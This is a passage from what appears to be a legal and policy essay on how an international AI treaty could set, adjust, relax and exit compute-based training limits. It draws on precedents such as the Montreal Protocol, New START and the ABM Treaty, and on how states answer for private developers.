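| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Meeting of the parties | Consensus, or two thirds with majorities of both developing and developed countries | Six months after notice | Only by leaving |
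| Montreal Protocol amendment | Meeting of the parties, then each state | Consensus or two thirds, then ratification | Over two years for Kigali; almost six to US Senate consent | Yes, by not ratifying |
| SOLAS technical amendment | Committee open to all parties | Two thirds | At least 18 months | Yes, by objecting in time |
| International Health Regulations amendment | World Health Assembly | Simple majority | 12 months after notice | Yes, by rejecting it within ten months |
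| Chemical Weapons Convention annex change | Executive Council, or the conference if a party objects | No objection, or consensus or two thirds in the conference | 180 days after notice | Only by leaving |

Each of these procedures takes about a year or more, including the time for circulating a proposal. A drafter who wants AI limits to change within months can copy the voting rules but will have to shorten the waiting periods.

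### How common these procedures are

Bélanger and Morin examined 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015. Just under half had their own amendment procedures, and some had several, for a total of 491. The researchers sorted nearly all of these into four types.

- Under a *Hard Veto* (34 percent), a change needs every party's consent and then binds them all.
- Under a *Soft Veto* (20 percent), any party can block a change, but once the parties have adopted it, a party can still stay outside it.
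- Under a *Soft Majority* (39 percent), a majority can adopt a change, and dissenters can stay outside it.
- Under a *Hard Majority* (6 percent), a majority can adopt a change that applies to every state that remains in the treaty.

Under these definitions, SOLAS and the health regulations use a Soft Majority, while the Montreal adjustments and the chemical weapons lists use a Hard Majority, which is much rarer. Only 16 of the procedures could bind a state that neither consented to a change nor left the treaty, because the other Hard Majority procedures treat a state that refuses a change as having withdrawn. Most of the 16 covered minor matters. A few let a majority impose important changes, but nobody had ever amended those treaties.

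Treaties with Soft Majority procedures had been amended 2.75 times on average, compared with 0.87 times for treaties with a Hard Veto and 0.10 times for treaties with no amendment procedure. Negotiators who expect to need changes are more likely to include an easier procedure, so these averages don't prove that easier procedures cause more amendments.

The United States and Russia belonged to treaties with a Hard Veto more often than other countries did, while China's treaties more often used a Soft Majority. Bélanger and Morin think this is partly because China joins fewer small agreements. American negotiators may still be reluctant to accept an AI treaty in which other countries could outvote them.

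### Whether an adjustment is law in the United States

Like other treaty obligations, an adjustment doesn't automatically bind American companies. The leading case on later decisions by treaty parties is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, a 2006 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court.

The case concerned methyl bromide, a pesticide that developed countries had to phase out by 2005 under the Montreal Protocol, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. The parties approved some American uses but had also decided that users should draw on existing stocks before companies produced more. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule allowing new production, and the NRDC, an environmental group, argued that it allowed more than the parties' decisions did. The Clean Air Act permits such exemptions only to the extent they are consistent with the Protocol,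 so in the group's view the EPA had broken American law.

The court disagreed. Judge Raymond Randolph called the parties' decisions "side agreements" made after ratification, and held that they were political commitments American courts couldn't enforce. He reasoned that if they were law, either Congress had given lawmaking power to an international body, or the parties could amend a treaty without the Senate. He interpreted the Clean Air Act in a way that avoided this problem, so the court never decided whether Congress could give a treaty body such power.

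No appeals court appears to have settled whether this reasoning extends to adjustments. There are good grounds for treating them differently from the decisions on methyl bromide. The Senate consented to Article 2(9), which makes adjustments binding on every party. Congress also defined "Montreal Protocol" in the Clean Air Act to include adjustments that the parties adopt, and the definition doesn't mention their other decisions. But Randolph's constitutional concern applies to adjustments too, perhaps more strongly, since a two-thirds vote could impose one on the United States.

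The Clean Air Act makes the legal status of an adjustment a less urgent question because it puts an American regulator between the treaty parties and the companies. Under section 606, if the parties modify the Protocol to require a faster phase-out schedule, the EPA must issue one by rule, after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. The EPA issued its final rule on the November 1992 adjustment in December 1993, less than three months after the adjustment took effect. Companies then had to obey a federal regulation that rested on an act of Congress, whatever the legal status of the adjustment itself.

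Section 606 only allows the EPA to tighten a schedule. The Clean Air Act would have ended American production of methyl bromide in 2001, four years before the Protocol's deadline, and Congress had to pass a law in 1998 to give farmers the extra time. An AI treaty with relaxation conditions, which loosen a limit once developers or governments have met them, would need an American statute that lets the regulator raise a threshold as well as lower it.

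### What to leave to an adjustment

Treaties commonly let a majority change numbers, dates and lists, but require each state's consent to new kinds of duty. ICCAT, which manages Atlantic tuna fishing, has to decide whether an amendment creates new obligations, because this determines how the amendment enters into force. Under the International Plant Protection Convention, according to Bélanger and Morin, an amendment that two thirds of the parties have ratified binds the rest only if it creates no new obligations.

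Treaties differ in which changes require an amendment. Adding a chemical requires one under the Montreal Protocol but only an annex change under the Chemical Weapons Convention. That is because the Montreal Protocol restricts only the chemicals it lists, so adding one creates a new duty, while the Chemical Weapons Convention already bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Novichoks were therefore illegal as weapons in 2018, before they were listed, and listing them mainly added rules on declarations and inspections.

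An AI treaty could follow the second approach. Its main text could require each party to make developers test any model that may pose a serious international risk, and an annex could specify which models those are. The parties could then adjust:

- the compute threshold, within a range that the main text sets
- the list of tests
- the method for counting FLOP
- the dates by which developers must comply

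A requirement to stop training a model, accept inspections by foreign officials, restrict the publication of research, or make a new payment would be a new obligation and should go back to the parties for ratification.

A large enough change to a number can have the same effect as a new obligation. Lowering the threshold for the testing promise from 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP would extend it from a small group of very large companies to many universities and small firms that nobody had in mind when the legislatures voted. A new counting method could have a similar effect without changing the number, so the treaty's range should apply to both.

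The treaty should also specify exactly what the parties' meetings can decide. The Institut de Droit International, in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty* (2023), notes that some treaties leave this open. For example, the London Convention, on dumping waste at sea, lets its parties consider "any additional action that may be required". If the parties to an AI treaty lowered a threshold under a phrase like that, a government that disliked the result could say it had never agreed to give them that power. Given the methyl bromide case, an American developer could probably ignore the new threshold too.

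Treaty changes that need ratification can take effect sooner if the parties agree to apply them provisionally. The parties to the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, agreed to do this when they revised it in December 2024. Countries had until 3 March 2025 to opt out, according to IISD, a research institute. The changes formally enter into force only after three quarters of the parties have ratified them, and only between those that have. A government can apply a change provisionally only as far as its domestic law allows, so an American president would still need authority to impose any new duty on developers.

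### Who could change the limits in the AI drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty with a full set of voting rules. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The researchers describe these numbers as guesses that need further study.

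An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. It would act by consensus, so either country could block any decision. A technical body would test new models to see whether the thresholds still made sense, and would propose changes that either Council member could veto. If waiting would create a security risk, the technical body's Director-General could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

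This would be much faster than any of the older treaties, but the draft leaves gaps. It doesn't specify whether an ordinary change needs the Council's approval or takes effect if neither member vetoes it. If a veto is the only safeguard, a government could be bound by a change because its officials were slow to respond. Nothing prevents a Director-General from using the emergency power to raise a threshold as well as lower it, or from reissuing the same change every thirty days.

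An emergency change would also be difficult to apply in the United States. Under the reasoning in the methyl bromide case, an order from the Director-General would not by itself bind an American developer. A regulator that had to consult the public before issuing a rule could easily take longer than thirty days. The American statute would have to let the regulator impose a temporary limit immediately and take comments afterwards.

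Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the Council could even amend the main text on its own. It would send proposed amendments to all parties with an explanation, but the amendments would take effect once the Council's members agreed. Other countries could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. The researchers argue that this reflects which countries hold power over AI, and that the agreement can respond faster if fewer governments have to approve a change. They add that requiring consensus protects the limits against short-term pressure to weaken them. But it would also let either government block a tighter limit that the other considered urgent.

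A related text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives more countries a vote. It was published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and it borrows its institutions from the Chemical Weapons Convention and its voting rules from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Article III creates a council of fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, and the other ten members are elected. The council must try to reach consensus on a change to a threshold, but if it fails after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting can decide. The quorum is ten, so six votes could be enough to lower the limit for every country, including the United States and China, and it is hard to imagine either government ratifying this.

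The voting rules also contain a loophole. Under Article IV, two thirds of the council must approve an exemption for a particular activity, such as a large training run for medical technology. But a simple majority could raise the threshold for everyone, which would allow the same training run and many others.

Some of the powers in this text go well beyond adjustment. Under Article VIII, a division of the new agency would classify types of AI research as "Controlled" or "Banned", and each party would have to prohibit the banned types. Agency staff could therefore require a country to outlaw previously legal research. Legislatures are likely to regard that as a new obligation, even though the agency would only be reclassifying the research.

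Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten propose a different arrangement, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Models above a compute threshold would need audits, overseen by an international network of AI safety institutes that could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Much of the adjusting would happen case by case as the institutes judged individual models, so the treaty's text could stay the same. This puts a lot of trust in the institutes. Such a treaty needs voting rules both for pausing a model and for changing the threshold, and each country would have to give a domestic body the power to enforce a pause, which the American testing centre does not have.

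### Whether states have really consented

The main objection to all these procedures is that a state may end up with obligations it never accepted. Tacit acceptance can bind governments that don't have enough officials to study every proposal before the deadline. When a majority can bind everyone, even a government that studied a change and voted against it has to comply. Legislatures have a similar complaint, because they may have approved a treaty years before anyone thought of the limit that now applies.

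The usual answer is that the state consented when it ratified the procedure. This is persuasive for the Montreal adjustments, which can change only the limits on chemicals that each party has already agreed to control. It is much weaker if the treaty sets no bounds on adjustments, because a legislature can't meaningfully approve a threshold that could later be set at any level. A range in the main text helps, as it does in an American statute, because the legislature can vote on the strictest limit that the treaty allows.

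Legislatures can also require early notice of proposed changes. When the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the president to notify its Foreign Relations Committee within ten days of receiving a proposal to add a chemical to the treaty's lists. Senators can then object before the United States takes a position.

The legal scholar Curtis Bradley proposed a further safeguard in *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003). American courts would presume that decisions of international bodies are not self-executing, so Congress or an agency would have to put them into effect, as the EPA does with the Montreal adjustments. This would protect American companies from rules that no American official has adopted, but the United States would still breach the treaty if nobody adopted them.

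An opt-out answers the objection most completely, but it suits health rules better than limits on AI training. If a country with a leading developer opts out of a lower threshold, the change loses much of its value, and other governments may refuse to hold back their own companies. If a country without any frontier developers opts out, companies might move their training there.

Defenders of majority voting also point out that a dissatisfied state can leave, which is true of the Montreal Protocol, at least formally. Under the MIRI draft, however, a departing state would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips, so leaving would not restore its freedom to train models. Most parties to the draft would also have no vote on changes, which makes their consent far weaker than in any of the older treaties.

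The amendment rule in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere is a compromise. According to the text in Hansard (1963), the record of debates in the British Parliament, an amendment binds every party once a majority have voted for it and ratified it, but that majority must include the three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. In 1991 other countries used the clause to call a conference on banning underground tests as well, but American and British opposition was enough to block the amendment.

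An AI treaty could require the same majority without requiring ratification. A new threshold would need the agreement of the United States, China and a majority of the other parties. This would be slower than leaving the decision to the two governments, and either could still block a tighter limit. But neither could be outvoted, and the two together could not impose a limit on the rest of the world.

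## Setting thresholds, time limits and exit terms

Besides a voting rule, the adjustable part of an AI agreement needs a measure, such as training compute, and a trigger for changing the limit. It also needs a date for the next review, an expiry date (or a decision not to have one), and a notice period for withdrawal.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

MIRI's draft treaty sets a ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and a monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP. These thresholds would go out of date because developers keep finding better algorithms and data, which reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which this computation falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer can train a more capable model every year without exceeding the ban threshold.

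To keep the permitted capability constant, the limit has to fall as fast as efficiency improves. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a limit that starts at L should be L/rᵗ after t years. With a threefold yearly improvement, the ban line would fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and about 1.4 × 10²¹ after six. The monitoring line would fall by the same factor, from 10²² FLOP to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ after six years.

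Nobody knows the yearly rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it at roughly 2 to 6 times, citing a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, within a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Its central estimate rises to 9 for only the models with the most efficient algorithms of their time. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

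| Yearly improvement | Ban line after six months | After one year | After six years | Time until the ban line reaches 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.1 × 10²³ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²² | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 5.8 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 years |
| 60 times | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.1 × 10¹³ | 1.1 years |

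The last column matters because the monitoring threshold starts at 10²². If nobody has lowered it by then, a developer can train a model as capable as those the treaty originally banned without telling anyone.

If the parties adjust the ban line every six months, then just before each adjustment it would be about 1.7 times too high if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 2.4 times too high if it improves sixfold. If a change instead takes six years, about as long as the US Senate took to consent to the Kigali Amendment, the line would be 729 times too high at the slower rate and more than 46,000 times too high at the faster one. Even at the slower rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce a model that would have needed about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the treaty began. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety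 Report 2026*, so the ban would let developers reach that frontier after initially keeping them well below it.

Lower limits are also harder to enforce. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) unmonitored, partly because they would need about two years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency tripled every year, the same chips could train an equally capable model in a day after six years. To keep the original safety margin, the cluster limit would also have to fall, reaching a single chip after about two and a half years. Lowering the limits therefore can't work indefinitely. Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if, for example, one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. This is the main reason the MIRI draft also restricts research into more efficient methods.

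### What the calculation assumes

The calculation uses the same constant rate of efficiency improvement for training runs of every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. An influential earlier estimate put the gain over a decade at 22,000 times, or about 2.7 times a year. But for very small runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could have been only 20 times, or about 1.35 times a year. If smaller runs do benefit less, the ban line would not need to fall as steeply as it does in the table, though 10¹⁶ FLOP is far below any limit under discussion.

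Progress is also uneven. The same work attributes 72 percent of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the switch from an older design to the transformer, which modern language models use. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. A treaty that allowed only yearly adjustments could be badly out of date a month after a similar invention.

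A research ban would slow the decline if it worked. The calculation also assumes that a given level of capability stays equally dangerous. If hospitals and power companies became much better at stopping cyberattacks, for instance, the parties might reasonably raise the permitted level of capability.

### Why compute is an imperfect measure

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can estimate the number of operations in advance, and an inspector can check that number against the chips. Compute is only a proxy for danger, though, and developers can get around a compute limit in several ways.

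A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, which adds nothing to its training total. A developer could also split a training run across many clusters that are each too small to require monitoring, or start from an existing model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many were public. The MIRI draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the treaty.

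The counting method can create loopholes too. Chips can perform the same training with more or less precise numbers, so a developer could reduce its official count by changing the number format. The draft guards against this by using whichever of two counting methods gives the higher total.

### Triggers and review dates

Tests can partly correct for a poor measure. The MIRI draft lets the technical body test models trained within the limits to see whether the limits should change. A drafter could also make the adjustment automatic. If a model trained below the ban line passed a listed test for a dangerous ability, such as automating AI research, the line would immediately drop below that model's training compute.

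The weakness is that the dangerous model would already exist, and Barnett points out that a government may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. An earlier trigger would help. For example, an expert panel could track how much compute developers need to reach a fixed set of test scores, and the compute limit would halve whenever that amount halved. The limit would halve about every seven and a half months if efficiency improved threefold a year, and about every four and a half months if it improved sixfold.

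The treaty could also schedule the limit to fall to a third of its previous level each year unless the parties decide otherwise. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the scheduled limit would be twice too high after one year and 64 times too high after six. That error is large but far smaller than a fixed limit would produce, and regular reviews could correct it. Deadlock would also do less harm, because the limit would keep falling while the governments argued.

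Six months is a sensible interval for reviewing the number. The parties also need to review the agreement as a whole, because it may stop being worth keeping even if everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while their stock of chips doubles every six months. The longer the pause lasts, the more chips the country that is behind has, and the faster it can catch up if it secretly resumes development. In the model, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years, which leaves the leader less time to respond.

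The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries also do matched, verified safety research, the agreement holds for 25.5 months. These figures depend on assumed national interests and on numbers from a scenario, so they aren't forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests holding the first full review within about a year, well before MIRI's first review conference at three years.

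### Finke's relaxation conditions

A government may be more willing to accept limits if it knows what would end them. The MIRI draft has no expiry date. MIRI's researchers suggest that conditions for lifting the restrictions might include years of demonstrated success in alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), expert consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored AI project. They leave the details open.

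*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines such relaxation conditions in detail. In its scenario, NATO's members and China have signed a cap on training compute, but some countries with a smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI have not. The parties cannot remotely switch off one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

He judges each possible condition by four criteria, which he ranks in this order:

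- *Accuracy* is how well the condition tracks whether the risks have really fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- *Preservation of sovereignty* is how far a government keeps a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
- *Verifiability* is how clearly all the parties can tell that the condition holds.
- *Precedent* is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

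His grades are as follows.

| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
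| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Leaving the conditions to be specified later | N/A | High | N/A | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but it expires whether or not AI has become safer. If developers expect the parties not to renew the agreement, they can spend its last months preparing for much larger training runs. A period without incidents is weak evidence that raising the cap is safe, because models below the cap may be harmless when larger ones would not be. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also deliberately cause an incident. A global project would reduce racing between companies, but it might become more powerful than governments would tolerate. If the limits ended only once a particular country joined, that country could keep them in place by refusing.

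Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. Preparedness covers safety research and society's ability to cope with cyberattacks or mass unemployment. A council of experts could decide when there had been enough progress, but governments might disagree with how it weighed different risks. More specific conditions might reduce such disagreement. One of Finke's examples is that a model above a set level of capability produces no harmful output when well-paid testers attack it for a fixed time.

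His own evidence shows how hard it is to write such a test. In one exercise, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours on a protected system, and none of them got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a public challenge, several people succeeded within five days. Whether the system met a relaxation condition could therefore have depended on who did the testing.

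Finke concludes that the parties should impose the limits first and agree on the conditions later. He models this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. The AI agreement would last five years, and a new organisation would use that time to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any party could also withdraw with four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

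### Testing the five years and the four months

This recommendation combines two arrangements that Finke grades low on accuracy, although he ranks accuracy first. Both a time limit and a right to withdraw can end the restrictions while AI is still dangerous. How well the plan works depends on the conditions that the new organisation writes, and the parties may never accept them.

Under the plan, the agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree to extend it. A government that wants the limits gone can therefore refuse every proposal and wait. If the existing limits instead stayed in force until the parties adopted new conditions, that government would have a reason to negotiate.

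Five years is also a long time to keep a cap fixed. If efficiency triples every year, a given amount of compute will do as much by the end of the term as 243 times that amount does at the start. If efficiency grows sixfold every year, the multiple is 7,776. Finke acknowledges that a compute cap doesn't stop AI progress. His five-year term would work better if the parties could lower the cap every six months and the relaxation conditions applied only to raising it.

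He bases the notice period on how fast a country outside the agreement could build a data centre. In his scenario, that country acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts construction. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but the fastest completed expansion took about four months. A party that can leave within four months can resume larger training runs before the outsider's data centre is ready. A four-month notice period would be shorter than most, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements examined by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos and co-author Allison Nau.

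The reasoning depends on the parties seeing the construction as soon as it begins. If they need two months to notice it and decide what to do, the outsider's data centre could be running for two months before they are free to respond. But the outsider still has to train its model after finishing the building, while the parties already have chips, so the two delays could cancel out.

The size of the cap is a bigger problem. Finke assumes a limit close to what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The MIRI draft's limit is far lower, and about 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days. Countries outside such an agreement might already have enough chips for a run of that size. If so, construction times would be irrelevant and no practical notice period would be short enough. The parties would then have to rely on tracking chips and reducing outsiders'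 incentive to use them.

Finke would omit the right to withdraw if no outsider could realistically develop frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships and barred parties from leaving before the end of 1936. Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest date it allowed. The treaty is a good example of binding parties for a fixed term, but not of keeping them afterwards.

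### Extension and suspension: New START

The New START treaty, which Barack Obama and the Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, shows what executives can do with a time limit. Each country could deploy at most 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads and 700 missiles and heavy bombers, and could inspect the other's facilities up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

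The New START treaty was to last ten years from February 2011, with an option to extend it by up to five. On 3 February 2021, two days before it was due to expire, the United States and Russia exchanged notes extending it for the full five years. President Biden did not ask the Senate to vote again, because the treaty it had consented to in December 2010 already contained the extension clause. Russia treated the extension as requiring ratification by its parliament. Both chambers passed the ratification law on 27 January, the day after Biden and Vladimir Putin spoke by telephone, and Putin signed it two days later. The case shows that a domestic vote need not cause delay if the government controls the legislature.

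On 21 February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Finke notes that Russia accused the United States of failing to comply. The treaty allowed withdrawal on three months' notice but had no suspension clause, and the State Department called the move legally invalid. Russia stopped exchanging data and continued to refuse inspections, but said it would respect the numerical limits. The Russian law on the suspension let the president decide when to resume. The United States withheld data in response. A government can thus stop the parts of a treaty that let others check its conduct while claiming to keep the rest.

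New START expired in February 2026, after the United States and Russia had used the full extension it allowed. Extending it again would have meant amending the treaty, which normally requires Senate approval. Russia offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but said it got no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In October the Kremlin was still calling for urgent negotiations.

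Trump wanted any new agreement to include China, which has far fewer warheads and wanted the United States and Russia to cut theirs first. He met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for the first talks between leaders on nuclear arms control since the expiry. They promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). Officials had not expected a major deal (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026).

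An AI treaty could avoid this by letting executives renew it repeatedly for a year or two at a time. It could also keep the limits in force for a fixed period while the parties negotiate a replacement. Each legislature would need to approve these clauses when it approved the treaty.

### Exit: the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no expiry date, but a party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty had jeopardised its supreme interests.

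President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and it left six months later. He argued that the treaty hindered the country's defense against missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. The Senate had consented to the treaty by 88 votes to 2, but Bush did not ask Congress to approve the exit. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, but a federal judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the president had needed approval. The day after the United States left, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty on cutting nuclear warheads that had never been implemented.

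The requirement of extraordinary events did little to restrain Bush from leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, because the departing government decides whether such events have occurred. In practice, such a clause delays an exit and obliges the government to give a reason. Trump later left the Paris Agreement, also without a vote in Congress, and leaving the Iran deal required even less. An AI treaty could define extraordinary events to include, for example, a verified training run above the ban line by a country outside the treaty. The other parties would then have clearer grounds for calling an exit unlawful.

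| Agreement | How long it lasts | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | Two years |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | Six months |
| New START | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 90 days |
| MIRI draft | Unlimited | Twelve months |
| Finke's proposal | Five years, plus a possible two | Four months |

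### Making limits harder to loosen than to tighten

An executive that can lower a compute threshold in a month can usually raise it just as quickly. Developers would often press for an increase, since they bear the direct cost of the limit. Requiring the United States and China to agree on any increase would not prevent one if both governments wanted their companies to train larger models.

Drafters can set different rules for lowering a threshold and for raising it. A simple majority could lower the threshold with almost immediate effect, while raising it would require consensus, a published expert finding that the relaxation conditions hold, and a six-month wait before the change applies. The emergency power in the MIRI draft currently allows changes in both directions, but drafters could limit it to reductions.

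The parties could make every increase in the threshold expire after a year unless they voted to keep it. The range in the treaty's main text would also cap any increase.

The Paris Agreement has a mild version of this asymmetry. A country may adjust its climate target at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Lawyers disagree about whether this wording forbids a weaker target or only discourages one, so an AI treaty should state any prohibition outright.

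Congress has barred the Energy Department from weakening an efficiency standard for household appliances once it has issued one. In January 2001, the outgoing Clinton administration published a demanding standard for air conditioners, and the Bush administration replaced it with a weaker one. A federal appeals court ruled in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004) that the replacement was illegal, and the stricter standard took effect. A similar rule in an AI statute would stop a president from loosening a domestic limit without Congress, even if the other governments agreed to the change. The rule would need an exception for commitments that set conditions for relaxing a limit, or Congress would have to vote on every increase in the limit.

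One-way rules make mistakes hard to correct. If the parties lower a threshold too far, they may block useful medical or scientific models for years, and governments that fear this may refuse to lower it at all. Temporary reductions would ease the problem. The parties could quickly lower a threshold for a few months, then require a larger majority to make the change permanent.

The notice period for leaving the treaty should be longer than the time it takes to raise the threshold, as MIRI's proposed twelve months would be. If raising the threshold takes six months and requires consensus, while leaving takes four months and needs no one's permission, a government that wants larger training runs will threaten to leave. But a government facing a long notice period may stop complying instead, as Russia did with inspections under New START, so the treaty also needs a realistic way for governments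 to raise the threshold.

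## Turning a government's promise into a duty on AI developers

Treaty limits, review dates and exit clauses bind governments. A developer isn't a party to the treaty, and a court can't apply a non-binding text. So without a domestic law implementing the promise, a company can legally release an untested model. Whether its government has then broken the promise depends on how international law connects a private company's conduct to the state.

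### When a state answers for a company

What a private company does normally doesn't count as an act of the state. The UN's International Law Commission listed the exceptions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which international courts often rely on. A company's conduct is the state's own if:

- the law has given the company governmental powers and it is using them
- the company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control
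- the state acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own

A government laboratory is part of the state, so the state would be in breach if the laboratory trained a model above an agreed limit. The state would probably also be in breach if its military instructed a company to train such a model. Funding the company wouldn't be enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it didn't attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States, because there was no proof that American officials had controlled the operations concerned. By that standard, a defence contract or a subsidised data centre doesn't make the state responsible for a company's training run. State ownership alone doesn't either, which matters for Chinese companies with state investors.

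A government can still be responsible for failing to control a company, because it has a duty of due diligence to take reasonable steps to prevent private conduct that harms other states or violates a treaty. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, and the British government failed to stop them from leaving. In 1872, arbitrators in Geneva rejected Britain's argument that its domestic law gave it too little power to act and ordered it to pay $15.5 million. Similarly, an American president who promised that developers would test their models couldn't use the lack of a statute as an excuse.

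In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea issued an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies. A sponsoring state must pass suitable laws and enforce them, but it isn't automatically liable if a company breaks the rules. The chamber added that this due diligence standard can become stricter as scientific knowledge improves, and that it is stricter for riskier activities. The standard can therefore tighten without a vote, but neither governments nor AI developers can tell in advance exactly what it requires.

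A treaty can replace this standard with a stricter one. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, even when private companies carry them out, and requires states to authorise and supervise those companies. Under a similar clause for AI, a government would breach the treaty whenever one of its developers released an untested model. Governments would probably resist such a clause unless they already had the power to stop a release.

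### The domestic routes

American officials have several ways to make developers comply. The table lists them roughly from the quickest and weakest to the slowest and strongest, although an export-control order to a single company is both quick and strong.

| Route | Who can adjust it | How fast | How a developer can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The president or the buying agency | Days to months for new contracts | Refuse the business, protest the terms, or sue over retaliation |
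| Voluntary testing agreement | The agency and the developer | Days to weeks | Stop taking part |
| Export-control order or licence | The Commerce Department | Hours to days | Negotiate, or bring a narrow claim in court |
| Regulation under an existing statute | The agency | Often a year or more | Sue on the ground that the rule exceeds the statute or lacks good reasons |
| New statute | The legislature, or a regulator within set limits | Years to pass, then months to adjust | Challenge the statute's constitutionality or the regulator's decisions |

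### Contracts and testing agreements

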